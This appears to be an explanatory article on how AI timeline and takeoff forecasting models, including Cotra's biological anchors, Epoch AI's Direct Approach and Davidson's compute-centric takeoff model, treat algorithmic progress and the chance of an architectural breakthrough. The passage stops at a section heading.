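# How AI timeline and takeoff models represent the chance of an architectural breakthrough

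## What do these models forecast, and what counts as an architectural breakthrough in them?

AI timeline and takeoff models make quantitative forecasts of AI development. A timeline model forecasts when AI will reach a stated level of capability, and a takeoff model forecasts how long AI will take to go from one high level of capability to a higher one.

The models forecast different milestones. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which much of the later work builds on, forecasts when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI". The research organisation Epoch AI, in its summary of the report, explains this as AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, forecasts takeoff, measured as the time between AI being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive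 tasks and being able to automate all of them. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers both timelines and takeoff. It forecasts when an "Automated Coder", a system that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project, will arrive, and how long it will take to get from there to superintelligence.

For anyone preparing safety measures, the most important figure is the lead time, which is the time between a recognisable warning and the arrival of the capability. A forecast can get the date about right and still be badly wrong about lead time if it assumes smooth progress but progress comes in jumps. Estimates of lead time therefore depend heavily on how a model treats algorithmic progress, which means any improvement in methods that lets a given amount of computation produce a more capable system. Some of that progress is in architecture, the design of a neural network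 as distinct from its size, data and training method.

### Effective compute

Computation is easy to count. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and a training run uses some number of them. Ideas have no such unit. Forecasters get round this by converting better methods into the extra computation that would have had the same effect. Davidson writes the conversion as a product:

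effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

He sets efficiency to 1 in a base year, 2020. If one FLOP with 2025 methods achieves as much as ten FLOP did with 2020 methods, efficiency has risen to 10.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Forecasters measure its growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Two OOMs are a factor of one hundred. Growth in effective compute, in OOMs a year, is growth in physical compute plus growth in algorithmic efficiency.

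The remaining input is the requirement, the effective compute that a forecaster assumes the stated level of capability will need. If the requirement were 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) above today's largest training run and effective compute grew by 1 OOM a year, the largest run would meet the requirement in 6 years.

One OOM a year is plausible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, or about 0.6 OOMs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a set level of language modelling performance has halved every eight to nine months since 2012, which adds about 0.4 OOMs a year.

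The requirement is much less certain. Cotra based hers on estimates of the computation behind the human brain, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, objects that the step from brain-equivalent compute to general intelligence is "assumed rather than demonstrated". AI Futures Project instead extrapolates a benchmark trend in time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The forecasters guess what horizon an Automated Coder would need, then estimate the effective compute that corresponds to it. This is better evidence than the brain provides, but it still depends on that guess.

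The identity has no term for architecture, so a new network design can enter only as a rise in algorithmic efficiency, as would a better optimiser or a better way of encoding word order. Davidson states that his framework represents every form of algorithmic progress as more effective compute per unit of physical compute.

### Three ways to represent algorithmic progress

The simplest choice is a fixed rate of improvement. Cotra assumed that training efficiency would double every two to three years (0.10 to 0.15 OOMs a year), up to a cap, based largely on a study of image-recognition systems. The later estimate for language models is about three to four times as fast, but Gundlach and colleagues observe that many forecasts still assume smooth exponential gains in training efficiency. One example they give is *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. In *GATE*, spending on hardware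 and software research drives the rate, so more research makes efficiency grow faster but doesn't produce a sudden jump.

A forecaster who is unsure of the rate of progress can draw it at random. Monte Carlo runs are usually used for this. Each run simulates one future from one random draw of the model's uncertain inputs, and many runs together give a distribution of dates. Davidson did 10,000 runs, drawing new parameters each time. Within each run, however, progress stays regular. In Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model*, for example, algorithmic efficiency grows at every timestep by a baseline rate times a multiplier, and the growth slows as efficiency nears a limit.

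In the earlier 6-OOM example, physical compute grows at 0.6 OOMs a year. If the algorithmic rate sampled for a run is 0.2 OOMs a year, the run reaches the requirement in 7.5 years. If the rate is 0.6, it takes 5 years. This spread in dates reflects uncertainty about the speed of algorithmic progress, not the chance of a breakthrough. The faster run is fast from its first year to its last, so an observer in it would have noticed fairly early.

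The third option is to let jumps arrive at random. A jump is a one-off rise in effective compute caused by a breakthrough rather than by the usual yearly improvement. If a jump of 2 OOMs arrives at the end of year three in the example, the remaining time falls from three years to one, with no sign in the first three years that this would happen.

To put jumps into a model, a forecaster has to specify how often they happen and how large they are. The natural way to express frequency is a hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. For example, if an uncracked windscreen has a 5% chance each year of being cracked by a stone, the chance that it cracks within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

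The size of breakthroughs may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are rare but much more likely than under a bell curve. Adult height is close to a bell curve, and no adult is ten times as tall as the average. Book sales have a heavy tail, with most titles selling few copies and an occasional one selling millions. If breakthrough sizes are distributed like book sales, the typical past gain is a poor guide to the size of the next big one.

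Models of this third sort are scarce. The undated working draft *Pseudocode for the model* comes fairly close. It describes a simulation with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, each with an efficiency multiplier drawn from a lognormal distribution. Simulated research teams pick experiments, run them, and multiply total efficiency by the result. Progress is lumpy, but each lump is a single experiment. The lognormal's heavy tail also matters less than it seems to, because arrival dates depend on orders of magnitude, and the multipliers follow a normal distribution when measured that way.

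Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at AI Futures Project, has asked, without settling it, whether to model new paradigms "as a % chance per year of changing the slope" of the time-horizon trend. That would be a hazard rate for a change of speed rather than a one-off jump.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) distinguishes evolutions of the current paradigm, which a large research community is already working on, from true paradigm shifts such as completely novel architectures, whose effects it calls "near impossible" to predict. This helps explain the reluctance to forecast breakthroughs, and it is fair for any particular one, but it does not follow that a forecast should leave them out. An insurer can set a premium without knowing which house will burn because it has thousands of past fires to count. The chance of an architectural breakthrough is harder to estimate because AI has had very few major new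 architectures.

*From AGI to ASI* also suggests that paradigm shifts tend to come when the existing paradigm reaches its limits. If so, the hazard rate for breakthroughs is not constant. It would be low while ordinary progress is good and rise when progress stalls, so breakthroughs would partly replace lost growth instead of adding to ordinary growth.

### What a new architecture could do

The usual example of an architectural breakthrough is the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It replaced the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one word at a time, as the standard design for language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* calls the transformer a major advance and estimates that it improved language models as much as multiplying compute by 3 to 46 would have.

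A range that wide partly reflects noisy data, but it may also mean that one number can't describe such a gain. Gundlach and colleagues replace the number with a function. If the old method reaches a certain performance with training compute C, and the new method reaches the same performance with C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain. This function can behave in three different ways.

The function f(C) can be constant. For example, a design that needs a tenth of the compute at every scale has f(C) = 10. Effective compute can represent this exactly: the forecaster adds one OOM of effective compute a single time, which shortens the six years in the example to five.

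Alternatively, f can grow with C, which makes the improvement a scale-dependent gain. A language model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls towards a minimum as compute rises. The distance to that minimum follows a power law, proportional to C<sup>−a</sup> for the old design and C<sup>−b</sup> for the new one. Setting the two distances equal and solving for the compute saved gives a gain proportional to C<sup>1−a/b</sup>. If a and b are equal, the gain is constant. If b is larger, the gain grows with compute. With illustrative values of a = 0.06 and b = 0.09, making a training run 100 times larger with the new design shrinks the distance by the same factor as making it 1,000 times larger with the old one.

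Effective compute can represent this kind of breakthrough only if algorithmic efficiency is treated as a function of physical compute. The two growth rates then no longer add as independent terms, because buying more chips raises both. In the illustration, 0.6 OOMs of yearly growth in physical compute would count as 0.9 OOMs on the old design's scale. Because the breakthrough raises the growth rate of effective compute, a model that records it as a single step will understate it more each year.

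One awkward consequence of the amendment is that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues take a series of modern transformers that share the same design but are trained with increasing amounts of compute. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM but does not grow at all relative to an ordinary transformer. Another consequence is that the size of a jump depends on when it comes. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 commentary on these findings, points out that an algorithm worth a factor of 3 today might be worth 100 if researchers found it later and applied it to much larger runs. A forecaster who draws the date and size of a breakthrough independently would miss this.

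*Pseudocode for the model* lists "enabling scaling" as a type of algorithmic improvement, followed by the bracketed question "is this actually a thing?" The transformer seems to be an example. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of small sizes and found that the transformer's advantage widened with compute, though roughly the same loss floor fitted both designs. On that evidence, an LSTM could in principle match a transformer, but doing so would take an increasingly impractical amount of compute as the transformer was scaled up. However, the models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and nobody has trained an LSTM at the scale of a current frontier model to see whether the trend holds.

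The last possibility is that f(C) has no value. If the old design levels off at a loss of 2.5 and the capability needs 2.2, no amount of compute gets the old design there. There is then no quantity to divide by, and the gain from a design that does get there is, loosely speaking, infinite. Effective compute cannot express this. In a milder version, the requirement is finite but beyond any conceivable budget, say 10<sup>60</sup> FLOP. That number can go into the identity, but it rests on an extrapolation that nobody could ever check, and in practice the old design still can't reach the capability.

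Davidson's framework excludes the possibility that human-level AI requires a breakthrough. It assumes that some amount of compute would have sufficed to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, and that later progress only reduces that amount. A forecaster who doubts this assumption can't fix the model by adding a larger gain, because a gain, whether constant or growing, only brings forward a date that would arrive anyway. If a breakthrough is required, human-level AI can't arrive until someone makes the discovery, so the length of the wait depends on the discovery's hazard rate.

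People disagree about whether any such barrier stands between current methods and very capable AI. In the AI Futures Project post, Kokotajlo finds two candidates plausible: continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends, and learning from as little data as people do. He is not sure that AI needs either before it can dramatically speed up AI research, and he expects that once it does, such paradigm shifts will soon follow.

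## How do compute-based timeline models handle breakthroughs?

A compute-based timeline model estimates how much compute very capable AI would require, and then when a developer will be able to afford it. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report set the pattern in 2020, and Epoch AI's Direct Approach model followed it in 2023. Both treat algorithmic progress as a steady yearly gain up to a cap. Cotra and Epoch AI also thought that something better than steady progress might come along, and both allowed for it with a judgement that doesn't specify when it would happen.

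### How the biological anchors report counts better algorithms

The draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and then when some project will be able to afford that much, given cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms.

Nobody had trained such a model, so she took the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough and derived six estimates, or anchors, from it. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is the computation nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Three neural-network anchors assume a network that runs on roughly as much compute as the brain. The genome anchor assumes the same, but with only as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as the human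 genome has bytes.

For the neural-network anchors, the requirement is a product:

training compute = F × H × KP<sup>α</sup>

F is the compute that the model uses per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, and KP<sup>α</sup> is the number of data points needed to train a model with that many parameters. H, the horizon, is how many subjective seconds must pass before anyone can tell whether a small change to the model helped. Cotra put F at about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP and P at about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup>. With α near 0.8, a model of that size needs about 10<sup>13</sup> data points, so the product is roughly H × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, though her full distributions centre about ten times higher. H could be anywhere from one subjective second to many subjective years. Cotra named H as her biggest source of uncertainty,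 and it is why the medians of these three anchors range from 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP.

The formula holds architecture fixed at its 2020 state. Cotra set F ten times above her central estimate for the brain to reflect how sophisticated the architectures of 2020 seemed compared with biology. She took P from the ratio of compute to parameters in the most expensive existing networks. She points out that this ratio is only an empirical regularity; a designer could in theory build a network that uses a lot of compute but has very few parameters.

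If a new architecture eliminated the tenfold markup, F would fall by a factor of 10, and so would P. Under the formula, the requirement would then fall by a factor of 10 × 10<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 63 (1.8 OOMs).

The compute requirement assumes 2020 methods, so Cotra modeled later improvements separately. For each anchor, she assumed a cap on the total reduction from better algorithms and a halving time, the number of years they take to halve the requirement.

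| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Halving time | Gain per year | Cap on total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> | 3.5 years | 0.09 OOMs | 2 OOMs |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10<sup>31</sup> | 3 years | 0.10 OOMs | 2 OOMs |
| Genome | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 3 years | 0.10 OOMs | 3 OOMs |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 2 years | 0.15 OOMs | 3 OOMs |
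| Neural network, long horizon | 10<sup>38</sup> | 2 years | 0.15 OOMs | 4 OOMs |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 2 years | 0.15 OOMs | 5 OOMs |

The numbers differ by anchor because a requirement that is low to begin with leaves less room for reduction, according to a passage from the report quoted in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Progress also reaches the caps fairly soon. At a halving time of two years, researchers would use up the medium-horizon anchor's 3 OOMs in about 20 years, and after that no new idea would lower the requirement further.

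Cotra assigned 65% of her probability to the three neural-network anchors combined, 25% to the other three, and 10% to the possibility that all six are far too low. According to Epoch AI's summary, this gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

### Where the halving times came from

Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They retrained six open-source image classifiers from 2012 to 2019, stopped each one when it matched the accuracy that AlexNet, a landmark network, had reached in 2012, and counted the FLOP used. The 2019 network, EfficientNet-B0, needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The six results fit a trend in which the computation needed halves every 16 months, a drop of about 0.23 OOMs a year.

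AlexNet and EfficientNet are different architectures, so the trend includes whatever architectural gains occurred in image recognition over those seven years. But fitting a line through six points averages those gains into a constant rate of improvement. A forecaster who extrapolates the line assumes that future architectural gains will be about as large and as frequent as those in the sample, and that they will arrive evenly.

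Cotra then assumed a slower rate, with compute requirements halving every two to three and a half years instead of every 16 months. Her reasoning, which Hadshar reproduces, was that image classification is a narrow task with a clear benchmark, so large groups of researchers could work directly on reducing the compute it required. Nobody could do that for a transformative model because none existed. Progress would have to come as a by-product of work on other tasks, and it might need advances in several areas at once, such as vision, language and motor control. These considerations are sensible, but they all favor a slower rate. Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main component, and she expected many readers to change it.

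### Where breakthroughs entered

Cotra's report distinguishes between incremental progress, the steady gain from improving architectures and learning algorithms, and "breakthrough" progress. A breakthrough would reduce the difficulty of training a transformative model from "astronomically large" or "impossible" to "broadly feasible".

The halving times and caps describe incremental progress. Neither Epoch AI's account of the model nor Hadshar's comparison of its inputs gives a yearly probability or a size for a breakthrough. Cotra's definition of a breakthrough best fits the 10% probability she reserved for the case where all the anchors are too low, since such a breakthrough would bring some of those futures within reach.

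That placement would give breakthroughs very little influence on the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a breakthrough were 2% each year. The chance of at least one in thirty years would be 1 − 0.98<sup>30</sup>, or about 45%. Because this applies to only a tenth of the probability, breakthroughs would add at most 4.5 percentage points to the chance of transformative AI by 2050.

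Her definition also leaves out a case that matters more for the date. A single discovery might cut a requirement that was expensive but not impossible to meet, say 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP, by 4 OOMs. This isn't a breakthrough in her sense, because the old requirement wasn't "impossible". It can't be incremental progress either, because the medium-horizon anchor caps all algorithmic savings at 3 OOMs.

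Cotra handled the rest by judgement. She thought the model overstated the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation would cause delays, and understated it in the long term, because researchers would probably have found routes by then that don't depend on scaling up 2020 methods. She guessed that the two errors roughly cancelled at the median, which she rounded from 2052 to 2050. The chance of a wholly different route therefore affected her headline date only through her guess that it would roughly offset the possible delays.

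### The objection from paradigm shifts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum LessWrong and has long warned of the dangers of AI, argued against the whole method in the essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. Scott Alexander explained the dispute in *Biological Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

Yudkowsky objected partly to the anchors themselves. He saw no good reason to expect a designed algorithm to need about as much compute as a brain, or to expect researchers to search as wastefully as evolution did. Similarly, a telescope forms images in the same way as the lens of an eye, but the two differ by so many orders of magnitude that nobody would estimate the size of one from the other.

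The other part concerns algorithms. Cotra's model had a term for algorithmic progress, so her defenders could say that it already accounted for better methods. Yudkowsky answered that the term covers ordinary progress along a known path but leaves out changes of path. If the compute requirement halves every two to three years, a laboratory confined to ten-year-old methods could match a current system by using 10 to 32 times as much compute. That may be true of two successive image classifiers, but Alexander's comparison with aeroplanes shows where such a trade-off fails, since nobody could build one in 1900, however much they spent, though people could in 1920.

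He also argued that because researchers want results soon and cheaply, many clever people would look for a quicker approach if the existing one would produce results only in the 2050s. They would have decades to search and would probably find one. On this view, a late date from the model is evidence that something the model leaves out will happen first.

I find it hard to see how a forecaster could dismiss that last argument.

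Yudkowsky's argument is only a reason to forecast an earlier date than the model's. He did not estimate how often new paradigms arrive or how much difference one makes, so a forecaster who accepts his argument still has no number to add to the model. He also doubted that anyone could predict the timing of new paradigms.

Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, replied in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that critics had mistaken the method's purpose. He argued that the method assumes developers will build transformative AI by brute force, which they almost certainly won't, because they will take that route only if they find nothing cheaper. Since the method leaves out breakthroughs that could provide a cheaper route, the year in which brute force becomes affordable is a rough latest date.

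This is a good defence of the report as an argument that transformative AI could well arrive this century. It is less useful to people preparing safety measures, who need to know how early such AI might arrive as well as how late. It also doesn't fit well with how people used the report. Cotra gave 2050 as her own median, which is a best guess rather than a bound, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

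### What later data corrected

Alexander revisited the forecast in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, also on Astral Codex Ten. He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had checked the inputs to Davidson's model. That model extends Bio Anchors to include AI speeding up AI research, and most of Crox's corrections also apply to Cotra's model. The figures below are yearly multiples, and the later ones come from Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections of company plans.

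| | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch's later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Time to gain 12 OOMs | about 22 years | about 12 years |

The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3, and 3.6 appears twice by coincidence. Alexander gives the total distance as 12 OOMs, which would take a developer from GPT-3's 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to roughly the medium-horizon anchor. The slower rate is log<sub>10</sub> 3.6, or 0.556 OOMs a year, so covering that distance would take 12 ÷ 0.556, or 21.6 years. At the faster rate of 1.03 OOMs a year, it would take 11.7 years.

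Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall in yearly growth, measured in orders of magnitude. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of compute, but they ignored that training runs were getting longer. Correcting only the algorithmic rate reduces the 22 years to 13. When Crox put all of Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, the result was artificial general intelligence in 2030, compared with Davidson's own median of 2043.

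Alexander blames the AlexNet benchmark for the error. Measured rates of algorithmic progress vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task for which researchers had already found the obvious efficiency gains. This fits the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that some gains grow with scale, because a test that stops at AlexNet's accuracy can't measure improvements that appear only in much larger training runs.

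In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, and Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model. The superforecasters expected the computation needed for image classification to halve every 1.6 years, somewhat faster than Cotra's rates. But they also expected slower growth in spending and slower falls in hardware prices, and the model's median date for transformative AI moved later, to about 2090. Lengthening the algorithmic halving time to 2.7 years made no significant difference.

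Algorithmic progress looked like a minor input because nobody in the exercise tried a rate near the later estimate, in which the compute requirement halves in under eight months. Some teams noticed that past efficiency gains had been "lumpy" and lowered their forecasts for that reason. Lumpiness is a better reason to widen a forecast in both directions, since lumpy progress includes both long periods of little progress and sudden large gains.

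### Did the forecast need a breakthrough?

An error in a steady rate can matter more than a missing breakthrough. The faster rate covers 12 OOMs in 11.7 years, while the slower one covers 6.5. A forecaster who kept Cotra and Davidson's rates would have had to add jumps worth 5.5 OOMs to reach 12 OOMs by the same date. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates the transformer's contribution at a factor of 3 to 46, or 0.5 to 1.7 OOMs.

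Alexander concludes that Yudkowsky's paradigm shift had not come by early 2026 and that Cotra's expectation of smooth, measurable progress had mostly proved correct. He identifies two departures from the smooth trend. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, which Cotra knew about. Time horizons began to lengthen faster around 2024, when developers learned to improve answers by using more compute to produce them. He considers the second change interesting but too small to be what Yudkowsky had in mind. Still, a compute-based model can miss this kind of discovery, because Cotra measured training compute and this gain came after training.

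Alexander is generous to Yudkowsky on the incentives argument. Yudkowsky had in effect claimed that AI would arrive before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because someone replaced it. Alexander thinks the first is happening, which makes the prediction look good but leaves the part about new paradigms untested.

The case for smoothness has two weaknesses. The first is that the record is short. If a paradigm shift had a 10% chance of occurring each year, the chance of seeing none in six years would be 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or 53%, so the absence of one since 2020 would not be surprising even at that rate.

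The corrected rate also includes a past breakthrough, the transformer. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives the same threefold yearly gain as Epoch's column and takes it from the historical study of language models, whose data begin in 2012, five years before the transformer. The rate therefore averages the transformer's contribution over every year. Extrapolating it assumes that gains of that size will continue, whether from another architecture or from a larger number of small improvements.

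According to Alexander, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research had thought the model overconfident because it gave core inputs, including algorithmic efficiency, single values instead of distributions that change over time. This criticism applies whichever side is right about paradigms. Hobbhahn also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data. Cotra published aggressive and conservative versions of her forecast, but her best guess still put less than 10% on dates as early as the current median. If she had drawn the algorithmic rate from a wide distribution, some of her probability would have fallen on those dates, and a formal sensitivity analysis might have shown how much the forecast depended on that rate.

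### Epoch's Direct Approach model

Epoch AI's 2023 model samples its inputs, including algorithmic progress, from distributions. Like Cotra's model, it compares effective compute with a required amount, but it bases that amount on language models rather than the brain.

The starting point is a scaling law, a fitted formula for a language model's loss given its number of parameters N and its amount of training data D:

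L = E + AN<sup>−α</sup> + BD<sup>−β</sup>

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. As a model's loss approaches E, a judge needs to read more of the model's output to distinguish it from a human expert's. Epoch's researchers guessed how much text an AI would have to produce undetected before it could transform the economy, using a scientific paper as their reference point. Their 80% interval runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which puts the median near 21,000. They also guessed that a human judge needs about 53 times as much text as an ideal statistical one. At those medians, the AI has to go undetected by the ideal judge for about 400 tokens, and the scaling law gives the compute a model would need to do that.

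Epoch AI then shifted probability away from low compute requirements, because developers had already trained a model with about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP without getting transformative AI. In July 2023, it also adjusted for the possibility that researchers may find a more efficient way to automate reasoning than training a model to imitate human reasoning. Because of this possibility, Epoch regards the calculated requirement as a soft upper bound. It scaled the distribution by 5/7 around 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to turn the bound into something more like a central estimate.

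A requirement of 10<sup>32</sup> is 7 OOMs above that point. Five sevenths of 7 is 5, so the adjusted requirement is 10<sup>30</sup>, a reduction of 2 OOMs. A requirement of 10<sup>39</sup> falls to 10<sup>35</sup>, a reduction of 4 OOMs.

This is the closest thing in the model to an allowance for a breakthrough, and it answers Karnofsky's point about bounds with a number. But the model applies the saving from the first year of every run, when in reality a project in 2025 can't use a more efficient method discovered in 2040. The rescaling makes the forecast earlier on average without representing the discovery as an event.

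Ordinary algorithmic progress has three inputs:

- a baseline rate, which the main text puts at 0.4 OOMs a year (80% interval 0.244 to 0.775), from a study of computer vision;
- a domain multiplier, for how much faster or slower progress towards transformative AI might be than progress in vision, from a poll of Epoch's staff;
- a cap on the total gain, also from a staff poll.

The appendix, which gives the equations, uses a different baseline, a normal distribution with mean 0.55 and standard deviation 0.156. Its 80% interval is 0.35 to 0.75, which matches the default that Epoch dropped in July 2023. The table follows the appendix and adds the results for 0.4 in the last column. The table holds the baseline at its mean, ignores the cap and varies only the multiplier, which has a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.66.

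| Percentile of the multiplier | Multiplier | Gain per year | Gain in ten years | Ten years at the 0.4 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.36 | 0.20 OOMs | 2.0 OOMs | 1.4 OOMs |
| 50th | 0.66 | 0.37 OOMs | 3.7 OOMs | 2.7 OOMs |
| 90th | 1.24 | 0.68 OOMs | 6.8 OOMs | 5.0 OOMs |

Epoch later estimated a threefold gain each year, or 4.8 OOMs in a decade. Cotra's fastest halving time gives 1.5 OOMs. On both baselines, Epoch's earlier median was also below the later estimate, but its range included it, so Hobbhahn's remedy would have helped a good deal here.

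The cap matters mainly in the fast runs. Its median in the appendix is 5.2 OOMs, with an 80% interval of about 2.2 to 12. The model replaces v, the efficiency multiple that steady growth would have produced, with l(1 − e<sup>−v/l</sup>), where l is the limit. The result stays within 5% of v while v is a tenth of the limit or less, and levels off at l as v passes the limit. With the median cap, the run in the bottom row would level off in its eighth year and finish the decade at 5.2 OOMs instead of 6.8.

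The model completes each run by projecting training spending, capped at a share of world output, and how much compute a dollar buys. The forecast probability for a year is the share of runs in which effective compute has passed the requirement by then. With the default inputs, Epoch AI reports a 57% probability by 2030 and 85% by 2050. The median is 2029, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2025 and 2084. Epoch warned that these were extrapolations and not its overall view, and it has since switched off the interactive version.

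The 10th and 90th percentiles are almost six decades apart, but none of that spread comes from unexpected events within a run. The simulation draws the baseline rate and the multiplier once, at the start of each run. Plotted in orders of magnitude, algorithmic efficiency therefore rises in a straight line and flattens as it nears the cap, and no run can produce a sudden jump.

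## How do takeoff models handle breakthroughs?

In Cotra's and Epoch AI's models, the forecaster chooses the pace of algorithmic progress before the simulation starts. A takeoff model has to calculate that pace instead, because it covers a period in which AI systems would be doing some of the research.

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model calculates algorithmic progress with an equation that economists use for research in general. The equation produces smooth progress and has no term for a breakthrough. Davidson still thought breakthroughs were possible, so he adjusted the results by hand. He published enough detail for readers to work out roughly how much the adjustment changed them.

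### The gap, and how fast developers cross it

Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI being able to "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks and 100% of them, weighting each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. AI can readily automate a task if doing so would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. The length of takeoff is roughly the size of the gap between those two points divided by the speed at which AI crosses it.

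The distance is the extra effective compute that developers need to get from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do 100%. Davidson's best guess is 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), from 10<sup>32</sup> to 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP with 2020 methods, and he considers 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. The evidence is thin and mixed. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might be enough, for a total of about 5 OOMs. A very speculative extrapolation from human brains, where a 10% increase in size is associated with about five extra IQ points, gives only 1 or 2 OOMs. But if the last tasks require training on problems that take months, while the first 20% need only seconds of thought, the distance is more than 5 OOMs.

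A narrow gap can produce much of the effect of a breakthrough. If the gap is only one order of magnitude, ordinary growth crosses it in a year or two, and people see AI go from useful to capable of everything with little warning. Davidson's later adjustment therefore covers only the sudden gains that a narrow gap can't represent.

For the speed, he splits effective compute into three factors:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

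"Software" here means algorithmic efficiency. With human investment alone, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year while developers use a rising share of the world's chips for their largest training run, and by about 0.4 once that share can't rise further. At an average of 0.5, crossing 4 OOMs takes 8 years. In the full simulation, adding some bottlenecks lengthens this to 12 years, and then including AI's help with the research shortens it to 5.

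### Research effort as an equation

The help from AI works through research effort. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* uses a rule in which every doubling of cumulative research doubles software efficiency r times. In symbols:

S = kR<sup>r</sup>

yearly increase in R = I<sup>λ</sup>

S is software efficiency, R is all the research so far, I is this year's research input and k is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers getting in each other's way, so doubling the staff less than doubles the year's progress.

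Davidson's central value for r is 1.25, with a range of 0.8 to 5. At 1.25, doubling cumulative research multiplies efficiency by 2<sup>1.25</sup>, or about 2.4. Each doubling takes twice as much new research as the one before, so returns diminish.

He got r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Hernandez and Brown's image classifiers became more efficient at a continuous rate of 52% a year, and research input in computer vision grew by about 20% a year, which gives an r of roughly 2.5. He then halved it, in line with Cotra's slower rate. With research spending growing by 25% a year, the model's software improves by 31% a year, or 0.13 OOMs.

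That is slow by later estimates. Epoch's estimate of a threefold yearly gain equals 0.48 OOMs, or a continuous growth rate of 110% a year. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the growth of research input in language processing at 36% a year, and dividing 110 by 36 gives an r of about 3. This probably overstates what researchers contributed, because the calculation attributes all software progress to research effort, including the gains that Gundlach and colleagues traced to larger training runs.

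The calculation also depends on who supplies I. At the start people do, so I equals the number of human researchers, L. The model treats research as a large set of tasks, and AI takes over a growing share of them until it supplies all of I. At that point I equals C, the effective compute that developers devote to AI systems doing software research.

If AI takes over a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest. Total research input then rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x), as long as AI's output per task matches theirs. It can rise further if AI does far more work per task than people did, but the unautomated tasks limit the increase. Under Davidson's best guess for how well one task can substitute for another, the maximum factor is the cube of the minimum, or 1/(1 − x)³.

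| Share of research tasks automated | Smallest increase in research input | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

Because C is physical compute multiplied by S, better software leads to more AI research, which improves software further. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a short technical summary, gives the same kind of production function for hardware research and ordinary goods and services. At each timestep, the model computes all three outputs and uses them to update software, hardware, capital and the level of automation.

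In his post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses how much AI would speed up AI research at the start of takeoff. His conservative guess is that AI would do 20% of the cognitive work in that research and speed it up by a factor of about 1.3. His somewhat aggressive guess is 40% and a factor of about 1.8. This feedback makes takeoff as a whole about 2.5 times as fast.

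### Where the breakthroughs went

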